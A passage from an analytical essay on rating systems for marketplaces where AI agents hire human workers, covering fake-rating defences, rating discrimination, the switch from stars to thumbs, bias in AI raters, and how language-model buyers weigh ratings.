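Weighting ratings by the size of the job makes fake ratings more expensive. Suppose the worker's five honest jobs paid $50 each and each rating counts in proportion to the pay. To raise the average from 4.0 to 4.8, the worker must stage $1,000 worth of five-star jobs, four times the honest total, and the 10% commission rises from $10 to $100. The worker doesn't need $1,000 in cash, because the same $50 can be reused for twenty jobs. Weighting also disadvantages people who do small errands, because the rating for a careful $10 delivery would count a fifth as much as the rating for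 a $50 job.

A site can give more weight to raters with a long history, so that fake ratings from new accounts have little effect. A manipulator can get around this by opening accounts early and using them for a few ordinary jobs before posting fake ratings. On a new marketplace, nearly every honest buyer is new too, so the rule would discount many honest ratings.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends replacing the average with a median or a trimmed mean, which ignores extreme values. This works well when the rating scale has no limits, but poorly when ratings run from one to five stars. If a worker's five honest ratings are 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, the median is 4, and four fake five-star ratings raise it to 5. Raising the average to 4.8 takes twenty fake ratings. A marketplace that uses stars would do better to keep the average and limit how much any one owner can add to it.

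### Looking for the network behind the raters

Twenty accounts run by one operator usually leave traces. They may share an internet address or a source of money, rate the same few workers, or send payments that soon return to where they started. A marketplace that holds the payments can see all this and count the linked accounts as one rater, as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends.

AI buyers make some of these traces harder to interpret. A delivery firm may run fifty honest agents from one address and one bank account. Hundreds of unconnected agents may use the same language model and the same instructions, so identical comments no longer suggest a single author. RentAPerson's five-star sample review could appear word for word under many honest ratings. Payment flows are probably a better signal than wording, because the money from an honest payment doesn't return to the buyer.

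Amazon's experience suggests that detecting fake ratings quickly matters as much as detecting them accurately. A marketplace could hold ratings from new buyers for a few days to check them before publishing. The delay would inconvenience honest new workers, who most need their first ratings.

### Why cheap names cost honest newcomers

Someone who can start again under a new name has little reason to protect the old one. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out what follows for everybody else. In their model, a large number of people meet in random pairs, round after round, and each either cooperates or cheats. A few leave each round and newcomers replace them. The points that a person earns in a round are:

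| | The other person cooperates | The other person cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 1 | −1 |
| **You cheat** | 2 | 0 |

Everyone can see how each name has behaved in the past. Permanent names make full cooperation possible, because people can cheat a known cheat in return. This punishment fails when new names are free, because a person can cheat for 2 points, take a new name and meet a trusting partner in the next round.

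People can still keep order by making newcomers "pay their dues". Veterans cooperate with one another and cheat newcomers, who have to put up with it. A veteran who cheats another veteran earns 2 points instead of 1, a gain of 1. If the cheat then takes a new name and meets a veteran, they get −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. Cheating therefore leaves anyone who expects to stay worse off. But honest newcomers get cheated too, since nobody can tell them from returning cheats. The arrangement is also wasteful, because a veteran and a newcomer together earn 1 point (2 − 1), while two cooperating people earn 2.

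A gentler rule, trusting newcomers until somebody cheats and then punishing everyone, works in theory but collapses at the first mistake or act of malice. Friedman and Resnick proved that once a small share of moves are mistakes, no stable arrangement can achieve much more cooperation than imposing dues on newcomers. In a labour market, the dues would be low pay, small jobs and a place at the bottom of the search results.

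An entry fee could replace the dues. Cheats would have to pay for each new name, so it would be safer to trust newcomers. But Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee shuts out people who expect to earn little.

Suppose a marketplace charges $20 for every account, so that the twenty fake buyers cost $400. An honest newcomer pays only once, but a typical RentAHuman listing paid just $25 per worker in February 2026. A newcomer with a one-in-ten chance of getting one such job would pay $20 to earn $2.50 on average, and so would stay away. A cheat who expects a false record to bring in $1,000 would still pay the $400. The fee therefore does the most harm to honest people with poor prospects.

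A site could spare workers the expense by charging only buyers a deposit, which it returns if nothing goes wrong. Fake raters have to be buyers, and a person or firm that can afford to hire somebody can usually afford a deposit. However, workers could still drop a bad record and start again, and the deposit would put off an owner who wants one parcel collected and has no other use for the site.

| Rule | Cost of twenty fake ratings | Who else bears a cost |
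|---|---|---|
| No payment check | Nothing | Everyone who relies on the ratings |
| Paid job of $5, 10% commission | $10 | Nobody new, if the site charges a commission anyway |
| Ratings weighted by pay, honest jobs of $50 | $100 | Workers who do small jobs |
| $20 fee for every account | $400 plus commission | Every newcomer, most of all those with poor prospects |
| $20 deposit for buyers only | $400 tied up, plus commission | Occasional buyers |

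### Why a score that ignores names can always be copied

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that a large class of formulas, called symmetric, can't spot fake ratings without charging anyone. Symmetric formulas depend only on the pattern of who rated whom. If the accounts swapped names and the pattern stayed the same, their scores would swap too, which Traupman describes as invariance "under relabeling of nodes". An average is symmetric, and so is an average that gives more weight to raters who themselves have good ratings.

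Suppose Anna is the best courier on a site, with 40 excellent ratings from 30 buyers who have histories of their own. Ben, who has a poor record, creates a fake copy of the whole site, including Anna, her 30 buyers and every other account and rating. The real and fake halves now have the same pattern of ratings. A symmetric rule, which uses only that pattern, must give the fake Anna the same score as the real one, so Ben owns an account that ties for first place. Refining the rule doesn't help as long as it stays symmetric, because Ben can copy whatever information it uses.

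The example assumes that Ben can copy everything for free. A commission on each job makes copying expensive, so verified payments remain useful even though the theorem still holds and no symmetric formula can be safe by itself.

The other option is to drop symmetry and treat some accounts as special. For example, a buyer could trust ratings more when they come from people it has dealt with before. Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which such rules resist Sybil accounts. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021), Stannat, Ileri and colleagues later proposed stricter requirements for systems whose members do work for one another, such as file-sharing networks.

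*AgentValve* applies the idea to AI agents that pay for services. Each participant trusts certain others up to a fixed sum of money, and a payment can go ahead only if a chain of trust links connects the buyer to the seller, with enough unused trust on every link. The payment reserves that amount of trust, which becomes available again if the buyer is satisfied and is permanently lost if the buyer complains.

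Suppose honest participants have extended $20 of trust in total to a fraudster's accounts. Even if the fraudster creates 10,000 more accounts that vouch for one another for millions of dollars, every payment from an honest buyer must still pass over the links worth $20, so honest buyers never have more than $20 at risk at one time. In tests, the limit held under attacks with up to 10,000 fake identities. The tests used past Ethereum transactions and artificial workloads, so nobody yet knows how well the system would work in a live market.

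AgentValve also limits malicious complaints. A false buyer can destroy trust between honest participants by complaining about good work, but must first gain trust by paying honest sellers. If chains can have at most four links, each dollar paid to an honest seller can destroy at most three dollars of trust elsewhere. This protection against planted bad ratings would also help human workers.

Newcomers to this system also have to pay, because a seller without trust links can't receive payments. A new seller buys its first link from one of the trusted accounts that the system starts with. A human courier on a similar marketplace would have to pay for an introduction or know someone already on it.

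### Checking that a rater is a person

When one operator uses many names, a site can try to allow each person only one. Friedman and Resnick suggested "once-in-a-lifetime identifiers", which an independent body would issue after checking that the applicant is a real person with no identifier yet in a given field, such as delivery work. The identifier wouldn't reveal who they are. Cheats could no longer escape a bad record, so others could trust newcomers without requiring dues or fees. Ford and Strauss proposed doing the check at "pseudonym parties", social events that people attend in person to receive one online identity each.

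The marketplaces have started by verifying workers. Human Pages lets an agent check whether a worker has passed Gitcoin Passport, a service that collects evidence that an account belongs to a real person, and RentAPerson has a similar check. But buyers are the ones who rate workers, and on Human Pages verification is optional for buyer agents. It adds a badge to their profile but doesn't change what they can do. A verified worker could therefore still collect praise from twenty unverified buyers.

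An AI buyer can't prove it is a person, so a personhood check would have to apply to its owner. A marketplace could then count at most one rating per owner for each worker. That would reduce the twenty fake ratings in the example to one, while a firm that hires a thousand couriers could still rate all of them. Companies would need separate treatment, because one person can register several.

Identity checks don't stop bought reviews, however. The reviewers that He and colleagues observed were real people in the United States with ordinary accounts and a history of reviews. People also sell access to their identities, and some of the tasks on RentAHuman in February 2026 paid workers to open accounts elsewhere. The checks also exclude honest people, such as those who lack the right documents or have reason to fear a record of where they work. Even in the anonymous version, a worker with a permanent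 identifier can never get rid of an unjust rating, and AI buyers that judge deliveries from photographs will sometimes give one.

### When workers rate the buyers

Buyers can cheat too, and on Amazon Mechanical Turk they can do so within the rules. *Operating an Employer Reputation System* (Silberman and Irani, 2016) describes how a requester (the site's word for an employer) can reject finished work, keep it and pay nothing. The requester has to give a reason, but it can be a single letter, and Amazon doesn't settle disputes. Even an unfair rejection lowers the worker's approval rate, which shuts the worker out of some later tasks.

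Software was making such decisions long before language models could. A requester's program might send a photograph to two workers and, if their answers differed, to a third. It then paid the two who agreed and rejected the other's work, even though that worker may have been right. One requester told Silberman and Irani that reading a worker's email cost more than the task had paid.

In 2008 the two researchers built Turkopticon, a website and browser extension where workers rate requesters on pay, speed of payment, fairness and communication. By January 2016 it had 290,000 reviews of 42,000 requesters. About 1,000 workers wrote reviews in an average month. Most wrote only one, while a dozen or so wrote more than 50. The founders also report arguments over how to review properly, harassment, and suspicion that some reviewers secretly worked for requesters.

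Benson and colleagues tested whether these ratings matter. In their first experiment, they created employer accounts on Mechanical Turk and used Turkopticon to give each one 8 to 12 good ratings, 8 to 12 bad ones or none. Each account offered the same task, reading a grocery receipt for 20 cents. The accounts with good ratings recruited workers about 50% faster than the unrated accounts and twice as fast as the badly rated ones, and the quality of the work was the same.

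The researchers had planted those ratings themselves, so the experiment also shows that fake ratings work. On the afternoon of the third day, a worker published a list of the 24 rated employers, pointed out their similarities and suggested that fake accounts had written the reviews. The researchers then explained the experiment and promised to pay everyone. Real cheats would probably be harder to detect, because they would choose less similar accounts and spread them over weeks. Silberman and Irani called the study "ethically fraught but instructive".

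The second experiment tested whether Turkopticon's real ratings were accurate. One research assistant picked tasks from employers with good, bad or no ratings, and another did the work without knowing which was which. Well-rated employers paid about $2.83 per hour of work, about 40% more than the others, who paid just under $2.00. Around four-fifths of the difference arose because the other employers' tasks took longer than their pay justified, and one-fifth because those employers more often refused to pay. Employers with no ratings rejected roughly 4% of the work and those with bad ratings 7%, compared with just over 1% for well-rated employers. The ratings were informative even though volunteers had written them without any proof of a transaction.

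For a third test, Benson and colleagues used seven outages of Turkopticon's servers, which lasted about ten and a half hours on average. During the outages, good employers who seldom posted jobs lost workers, while well-known good employers gained some. Employers with bad ratings were little affected, presumably because their workers weren't using Turkopticon. Ratings of employers therefore help small honest employers most, since workers have no other way to know that they pay.

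These employers were all people, and changing names took them some effort, though at the time of the study a new requester account required only a form and a wait for approval. Benson and colleagues were puzzled that badly rated employers kept their names. Amazon later began to require a unique tax number, which makes it harder to start again under a new name.

An AI buyer can do it far more easily. On RentAPerson an agent needs only a name and an email address to register, and on Human Pages a new agent can start hiring at once. An operator could run an agent that collects work and refuses to pay until its rating collapses, then replace it within a minute. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model this choice for AI agents that sell services, and the reasoning also fits buyers who can keep work without paying. In simplified form, cheating pays when

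G + V₀ − κ − D > V

G is the gain from cheating once, V the future income from keeping the present reputation, V₀ the future income after starting again under a new name, κ the cost of the restart and D any deposit the cheat forfeits. Suppose an agent can gain $100 by not paying for work, its present reputation is worth $300, a new one is worth $250 and restarting is free. Cheating then yields $350, which is more than the $300 from honesty. Forfeiting a $60 deposit would reduce the yield to $290, making honesty the better choice.

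Gatta and colleagues add that a good reputation can give an agent more to gain from cheating. An agent that workers trust can hire more of them at once, so it could take more work without paying for it. Larger deposits help, but they also raise costs for honest agents.

Friedman and Resnick's result suggests that workers should make unknown agents pay dues, for example by demanding the full price in escrow before they start. This works only if workers can afford to turn jobs down. On RentAHuman, where applicants greatly outnumber places, a worker who insists on protection will usually lose the job to somebody who doesn't. Workers then pay the dues even when the buyer is the newcomer.

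A marketplace could attach workers' ratings to the owner who pays, identified by a tax number or bank account, and show them on every agent that owner runs, so that renaming an agent would not hide its ratings. An owner can also keep an agent's name but replace the language model or instructions behind it, a problem that human employers rarely pose. Workers then see a good record from last month next to an agent that judges their work by a different standard. Showing beside the ratings the date when the owner last changed the model would at least warn them.

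## Discrimination in ratings and the test of a simpler scale

A payment record can show that a rating came from a real buyer, but not that the buyer judged the worker fairly. A customer might sincerely give good work four stars without realizing that they would have given five to a worker of another race.

### How prejudice gets into a rating

Prejudice can affect a worker's record in three ways. Raters may give some workers lower ratings for equal work. Buyers may avoid hiring some workers, who then collect fewer ratings. Buyers may also hire people from every group but rate some groups less often.

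Suppose two groups of couriers work equally well. Couriers in the first group each get 40 jobs and 28 ratings, averaging 4.8. Those in the second each get 30 jobs and 18 ratings, averaging 4.7. A visitor who sees only the ratings can tell that couriers in the second group have ten fewer each, but not why. If the site also lists completed jobs, the visitor can work out the reasons. At the first group's rate of 70%, 30 jobs would have produced 21 ratings, so fewer hires account for seven of the ten missing ratings and customers rating less often account for three.

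The 0.1-star difference is harder to explain, because an outsider can't tell whether the work was equal. If the most prejudiced buyers never hire from a group, their harsh ratings also never appear, and the gap in stars looks small even though the exclusion is severe.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public profiles | Gaps in ratings and in numbers of reviews | Whether the work differed |
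| A platform's own job records | How often buyers hire, rate and mark down each group | Whether the work differed |
| Customers assigned to workers in rotation | Gaps in ratings when customers can't choose the worker | Differences that the records miss, such as manner |
| Identical work under different names | Harsher marks alone | Whether people rate the same way after a real job |

### What researchers found on real platforms

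For *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces*, Hannák, Wagner and colleagues (2017) collected 3,707 worker profiles from TaskRabbit, where customers hire people for household tasks, and 9,788 from Fiverr, which sells online services such as logo design. People on Mechanical Turk labelled each worker's race and gender from the profile picture, because customers also form their first impression from it. The researchers then compared workers with similar histories on each site.

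White women on TaskRabbit had 10% fewer reviews than white men with the same number of completed tasks. Fewer hires can't explain that gap, which suggests that customers reviewed the women less often. On Fiverr, Black workers had 38% fewer reviews than white workers, but that comparison didn't account for completed jobs. Customers may have hired Black workers less often, reviewed them less often, or both.

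Black workers also got lower ratings on both sites. TaskRabbit customers gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the average score was 0.98 out of 1 for white workers and 0.97 for Black workers. This small gap falls right at the cut-off for TaskRabbit's "Elite" badge, which was reserved for active workers with 98% positive reviews. On Fiverr, the regression results imply that a Black worker's odds of having a higher rating were about 36% lower than a similar white worker's, and an Asian worker's about 20% lower. Hannák and colleagues write in their closing summary that Asian workers got higher ratings, but their results show the opposite. Women on Fiverr had slightly higher ratings than men.

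The Fiverr averages may combine low ratings with missing ones. White workers had an average rating of 3.3 and Black workers 3.0, far below their medians of 4.8 and 4.6. Workers without a profile picture had a median of 0, which suggests that unrated workers were recorded as zeros. RentAHuman's listings appear to have the same flaw.

Prejudice may also affect the comments. In Fiverr reviews of Black workers, negative words were more often adjectives, as in "a careless designer" rather than "missed the deadline". Such wording presents one bad job as a lasting trait. TaskRabbit's reviews showed no clear pattern of this kind. All these findings are correlations, because the researchers couldn't inspect the work itself.

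Uber's ratings also raise a legal problem. In *Discriminating Tastes*, Rosenblat, Barocas and colleagues (2016) point out that a company may not dismiss people because of their race, but a company that dismisses people for low ratings may be acting on its customers' prejudices without being liable for them. At the time of their study, Uber drivers had to keep an average of around 4.6 stars. If 92 of a driver's 100 passengers give five stars and eight give one, the average is 4.68. If three of those 92 had given one star out of prejudice, the average would be 4.56 and the driver could lose the job. Rosenblat and colleagues interviewed drivers and studied their online forums, but they had no ratings broken down by race. They consider it an open question whether passengers rate minority drivers lower, and they think outsiders are badly placed to answer it.

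Restaurants give a cleaner test because diners don't pick their server. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality*, by one of the researchers, describes a study of 25 restaurants in an American chain that assigned customers to servers in rotation. After paying, customers could use a tablet to rate how likely they were to recommend the restaurant, from 0 to 10. Across 259,281 surveys from 2016, servers from racial minorities scored 0.6% lower than white servers, and women scored 0.8% lower than men, after accounting for experience, speed, workload and time of day.

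These gaps are well under 0.1 points, but the scores were so close together that losing 0.1 points moved a typical server from the 50th percentile to the 42nd. Managers used the scores to judge servers, who can lose shifts over low ratings. Only 18% of diners responded, and the researchers corrected statistically for those who didn't. They also concluded that racial bias was closely linked to customers' uncertainty about the service. Buyers on errand marketplaces have a lot of this uncertainty because they often deal with a courier only once.

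### An experiment that found no gap

In *Simulation Experiments On (The Absence of) Ratings Bias in Reputation Systems*, Thebault-Spieker, Kluver and colleagues (2017) expected to confirm bias in ratings and then test ways to reduce it. They showed people on Mechanical Turk a piece of freelance work, such as a critique of a school essay, with a photograph of its supposed author, who was Black or white and male or female. Each piece came in a good and a poor version.

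In four experiments with 818 participants in all, people reliably rated good work higher, by 0.32 to 0.85 stars in the three experiments where the researchers report the difference. The workers' race and gender made no significant difference, even as the researchers tried larger changes in each experiment, such as adding names typical of each group and having each person rate four workers. They concluded that any bias was probably smaller than 0.2 stars. According to GroupLens, their research group, the chance of a larger bias was never above 20%.

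A limit of 0.2 stars does not rule out the gaps that field studies report. The largest difference in these experiments was 0.07 stars, too small to distinguish from chance. If individual ratings typically fall about one star from the average, detecting a real gap of that size would take roughly 3,300 ratings per group, but the largest experiment had 420 in total. Participants may also have rated more carefully because they knew they were in a study, or less personally because they never met the worker.

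### From five stars to a thumb

In a 2025 *Nature* study, Botelho, Jun, Humes and DeCelles found a gap of 0.07 stars in the internal records of a platform that sends workers to do household repairs in the United States and Canada. Franklin reports in *Racial earning gap in gig work eliminated through new rating system* that the data cover 100,759 completed jobs and 69,971 ratings.

On the company's earlier five-star scale, white workers averaged 4.79 and non-white workers 4.72. Rotman Insights Hub's *When star ratings turn sour* reports that white workers got the top rating 86.9% of the time and non-white workers 83.4%. A worker's average rating determined the share of revenue they kept from later jobs, and non-white workers ended up earning 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned.

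Such a small gap in stars can cause a large gap in pay if pay changes at rating thresholds. In an invented example, workers who average at least 4.75 stars keep 55% of what the customer pays, and everyone else keeps 50%. On a $100 job, a worker with the average rating for white workers would keep $55, and one with the average for non-white workers would keep $50, or about 91 cents for each dollar the first worker keeps. Franklin notes that on gig platforms a tenth of a point or less can move a worker into a lower pay bracket.

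The company then replaced the stars with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. It did not announce the change, so customers could not prepare for it, and the researchers could compare the same platform before and after. According to the Institute for Gender and the Economy, both groups got the top rating about 95% of the time after the switch. Rotman Insights Hub reports no racial difference in earnings for the same job among workers who joined after the switch. These workers make the best comparison because they had no earlier star ratings.

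The researchers think five stars let people mark a worker down slightly while still believing they have given a good rating. A customer with a mild prejudice can give four stars to a non-white plumber who fixed the pipe and feel fair. With only two options, the same customer would have to rate good work as bad to mark the plumber down, and few will do that. Rice Business' *Thumbs Up* reports that 85% of the platform's star ratings were fives, so a four was a poor mark even though it feels generous.

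To test this explanation, the researchers publicly registered their plans and then ran online experiments in which participants rated workers of different races who had performed equally well. They also measured participants' "modern racism", a reluctance to acknowledge that racial inequality exists. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, the researchers' own summary, reports that people with such beliefs gave non-white workers low ratings more often on the five-star scale, and that the two-option scale weakened the effect. Some participants used the five-star scale but were told to consider only whether the work was good or bad. Among them, even people with stronger racist beliefs rated non-white workers higher than similar people without the instructions.

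The experiment with instructions is especially useful because it separates the effect of the question from the effect of the number of options. DeCelles calls it the most interesting discovery, according to the Erb Institute's *How One Simple Design Change Helped Eliminate Racial Bias in Customer Ratings*. A site that wants to keep its star ratings might get some of the benefit of a simpler scale by asking a clearer question.

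Lauren Rivera and András Tilcsik studied an earlier change of scale that also reduced a gender gap, at a North American university that moved its teaching evaluations from ten points to six. In the four most male-dominated subjects, men had received a perfect 10 in 31.4% of ratings and women in 19.5%, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Perfect 10’ wariness reveals gender bias in student evaluations*. On the new scale, men received the top score of six in 41.2% of ratings and women in 41.7%. The researchers' explanation, quoted in Mother Jones' *What the hell?* (2019), is that a 10 made people think of exceptional or perfect performance, which stereotypes associate more readily with men.

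The new scale changed the ratings but not the attitudes behind them. In Rivera and Tilcsik's experiment with an identical lecture, people were more likely to call the male instructor brilliant, whichever scale they used. Descriptive scales make ratings more informative, but a top answer such as "Best possible freelancer!" prompts the same comparison with an ideal, so a site that adopts one should check the results by race and gender.

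### The price of two options

A thumbs up or down carries less information than a star rating. Suppose excellent workers get the top star rating on 90% of jobs and adequate ones on 80%, but they get a thumbs up on 97% and 93%. By Garg and Johari's formula, a platform would then need about 2.3 times as many ratings to tell the two groups apart with thumbs as with stars. After ten jobs, about 74% of the excellent workers would have only thumbs up, but so would about 48% of the adequate ones.

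Botelho and colleagues reply that most customers already gave five stars, so the simpler scale lost little real detail. People may not make much use of that detail anyway. *Aggregation processes in customer rating systems* cites evidence that people tend to read both four and five stars as good, and both one and two as bad. But a program that ranks workers by average rating responds to even small differences, so the choice of scale matters more when the buyer is an AI agent.

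The lost information also makes the result harder to interpret. If non-white workers on the platform had done slightly worse work, a scale on which 95% get the top mark would hide that difference just as it hides prejudice. The experiments in which workers performed equally make prejudice the more likely explanation, but the platform data alone can't show which explanation is right.

The wording of the rating question may have changed along with the scale. Rotman Insights Hub describes the new question as whether the customer would use the worker again. If the old question was different, part of the improvement may come from the new wording. The researchers also studied only male workers on a single platform, and they ask others to replicate the work.

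A scale with only two options doesn't guarantee equal ratings. TaskRabbit's customers already chose between a thumbs up and a thumbs down in 2015, and Black workers still scored lower. Hannák and colleagues had no before-and-after comparison, so the gap might have been larger with stars. But even a small remaining gap can exclude workers if the cut-off is strict, such as 98%.

Botelho and colleagues suggest recovering some of the detail by asking several good-or-bad questions about clearly defined aspects of the job. A delivery form could ask whether the parcel arrived on time, undamaged and at the right address. Each question leaves raters little room to shade their answer, and the answers together give later buyers more information than a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They also propose letting customers add detail that doesn't affect pay, which would suit photography or design, where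 the difference between adequate and excellent matters more.

### Would AI raters be fairer?

An AI buyer can check a delivery without knowing who made it. A marketplace could therefore withhold the courier's name, photograph and biography until the agent has submitted its rating, which wouldn't work with a customer who met the courier at the door. RentAPerson currently includes the applicant's name in the message it sends the agent.

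The restaurant researchers inferred servers' race and gender from names alone, partly with a program whose makers report over 95% accuracy for gender and about 75% for ethnicity in the United States. Removing a courier's name would still leave clues to race and gender in the courier's writing or in a photograph of a hand holding the parcel.

Language models can react to clues about a writer's race without mentioning them. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) asked models about the writers of texts in African American English and Standard American English. The models matched the African American English writers with less prestigious jobs, although no text stated anyone's race. When asked about Black people directly, the models gave much more positive descriptions. Training with human feedback, a common way to make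 models behave politely, did not remove the hidden prejudice. These models are now old, and they judged people rather than finished work, but a courier's delivery notes are also short, informal texts that could reveal the writer's dialect.

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had several models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly varied names. Among candidates with similar qualifications, women got higher scores than men, the reverse of the bias that many studies of human raters report, while Black men got lower scores. The differences were small, enough to change the chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. A marketplace that tested its agents only for bias against women, or only for bias against Black workers as a whole, could miss the lower scores given to Black men.

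An agent can also copy human prejudice from a worker's past ratings. AI judges tend to move towards a score they have just seen, so an agent that reads a courier's average of 4.72 before rating a delivery may give a little less than it would after reading 4.79. If customers' prejudice caused that gap, the agent would repeat it even without reacting to the courier's race. Showing the agent only the instructions and the proof of delivery would prevent this.

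AI raters may also introduce new biases. The AI markers in Corsi and colleagues' study responded to writing style more than people did. If AI raters do the same, they may mark down couriers who write delivery notes in a second language, and those couriers may be more likely to belong to an ethnic minority. Human customers who never read the notes closely would not have this bias.

A two-option scale may reduce discrimination less with AI raters than with people. The explanation by Botelho and colleagues depends on people's reluctance to call good work bad, which a model may not have. But a coarse scale would still hide small differences. Suppose an agent scores each job from 0 to 100, with 20 points to a star, and takes off two points because of a courier's name. With star ratings that keep the decimals, the courier loses 0.1 stars on every job. If the agent instead only approves or rejects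 each job, and approves those that score 60 or more, the name changes the result only for work that would otherwise have scored 60 or 61.

In those borderline jobs, though, the courier loses the approval entirely. If 3% of deliveries are borderline, the courier loses three approvals in every hundred jobs because of the name. On RentAHuman and Pay Humans, approval also releases the payment, so the courier would lose the fee as well as a good rating, or would have to argue for the fee in a dispute.

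Measuring such effects costs a marketplace far less with AI raters than with people. It could take 1,000 past deliveries and have an agent rate each one several times, with the same photographs and facts but a different name each time, then repeat the test with the notes rewritten in another dialect. Because each delivery is compared with itself, detecting a gap of 0.07 stars would take far fewer ratings than Thebault-Spieker and colleagues would have needed. The site would have to repeat the test for each new model and include the instructions that owners typically give their agents, since a single sentence about partial work can change a model's grading more than any name is likely to.

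## How an AI agent uses ratings when it chooses a worker

A rating affects a worker's income only when a later buyer uses it. An AI buyer can use ratings when it searches the site, shortlists workers, compares them, and picks one. To see how much each use matters, imagine two couriers who both ask $40 for a delivery and have the same profile, except that one averages 4.7 stars and the other 4.9.

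A small gap between two couriers' average ratings may mean very little. Nine fives and a four average 4.9, and nine fives and a two average 4.7, so a single customer can account for the whole difference.

### Filters and sort orders

The marketplace's software runs the search, so a filter applies the same rule to every worker. If the minimum is 4.5 stars, both couriers pass and the difference in their ratings stops mattering. If the minimum is 4.8, the courier rated 4.7 is excluded, and offering a discount can't help because the agent never sees the price.

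Human buyers use cut-offs too. In *Tendem* (2026), an evaluation of a platform that combines AI with human experts, researchers hired freelancers on Upwork and preferred the cheapest applicant with a job success score above 80%, or a promising newcomer. Under that rule, an applicant with a score of 81% is preferred to one with 99% if they charge less. A high cut-off does more harm where ratings have inflated. On the labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied, the average rating had reached 4.85 by 2016, so an agent that accepted only workers with above-average ratings would have excluded a worker rated 4.7.

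Not every site lets an agent filter workers by rating. According to Mehta and Deshkumar, RentAHuman let agents search by skill, location and hourly rate in February 2026, and the profile fields they list include a verification badge but no rating.

Human Pages allows sorting by rating, which works like a minimum rating that changes with who else is on the site. If an agent reads only the first ten results and ten couriers have 4.8 stars or more, a courier with 4.7 doesn't reach the shortlist. The same courier would reach it if only five others had 4.8 or more.

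Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to search more widely than people, because an agent has time to read every review and compare every option. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents handle longer lists in a simulated market from Microsoft, where they ordered from restaurants and hired contractors for imaginary customers. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, the value customers received, after subtracting what they paid, fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Even a capable agent may therefore depend on the order in which a site lists its workers.

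### How much a fifth of a star is worth

After the shortlist, the agent has to weigh ratings against prices. Simple software can do this with a fixed formula. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, use one in a simulated market whose workers are AI agents:

score = reputation^0.6 × (budget / price)^0.4

Reputation runs from 0 to 1, so dividing the stars by five gives the couriers 0.94 and 0.98. The 4.7 courier can draw level by asking about $37.60 instead of $40. (The simulation also adds some randomness to the scores, so the higher score doesn't always win.)

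A language model usually has no fixed formula for weighing ratings. It reads a rating as one line of text among others, so researchers have to infer the rating's weight from the model's choices. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy a product for a typical person from an imitation online shop, which displayed eight products at a time, such as staplers or washing machines. The study randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges across 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories.

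They then fitted a standard choice model, in which each feature adds to or subtracts from a product's appeal. If products A and B differ only in their ratings, the model gives

chance of A / chance of B = e^(β × (rating of A − rating of B))

β is the weight of one star, which came out at 4.9 for Claude Sonnet 4, 8.3 for GPT-4.1 and 5.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A product that each model would otherwise choose 10% of the time rises to 15%, 20% and 16% with an extra tenth of a star.

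The weights for price and number of reviews make it possible to work out what the 4.7 courier would need in order to match the 4.9 courier, if the models treated couriers like staplers:

| Model | How much more often it would pick the 4.9 courier | Price at which the 4.7 courier draws level | Or number of ratings needed, compared with the 4.9 courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7 times | $22 | 11 times as many |
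| GPT-4.1 | 5.3 times | $14 | 9 times as many |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 times | $24 | 9 times as many |

The formula in the AI labour market requires a discount of about 6%, while these models imply 39% to 64%. The estimates come from shopping and may not hold for errands, where an agent could give more weight to availability or distance. But they suggest that a small, unfair difference in ratings could do a lot of harm. On the home-repair platform that Botelho and colleagues studied, white workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72. With these weights, a worker with a 10% chance of being hired at 4.72 would have a 14% to 17% chance at 4.79. The agent would pass on customers' prejudice through the ratings even if it never saw a name or photograph.

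Small rating gaps matter even more when the options are otherwise identical. In another test, Allouah and colleagues showed models eight identical products, one of which was rated a tenth of a star higher. The weights above predict that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose that product about 19% of the time, but it did so 71% of the time. GPT-4.1 chose it 85% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash always did. Couriers with similar prices and one-line profiles are probably closer to this case than to a set of varied products.

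*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) tested how GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash recommend skincare products. When one well-known brand and nine invented ones had identical details, the models recommended the known brand in all 670 trials. An invented brand won half of its contests with the known one when it had roughly a 0.075-star higher rating, 1.6 times as many reviews or a 7% lower price. Claude Sonnet was the hardest to sway. Across all trials, ratings, prices and reviews accounted for 82% of the variation in the models' rankings, and the brand name for about 1%. A familiar employer or university in a worker's short biography could break a tie in the same way.

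### The same choices made by people

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave 17 models and 30 people the same 50 pairs of products from a test shop. Each pair came from the same category, with ratings no more than half a star apart and prices within 50% of each other. In 14 of the models, a higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 34 to 81 percentage points. In people, it raised the chance by 5 points, too little to distinguish from luck in a sample of that size. Two of the other three models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 Nano, chose mainly by the order in which they viewed the products.

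Cherep and colleagues cite a field experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair, where an extra half star raised sales by about 5%. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but both results suggest that people give ratings only modest weight. Cherep and colleagues also cite evidence that customer ratings are often a poor guide to more objective measures of quality, which makes the models' strong reaction to ratings harder to justify.

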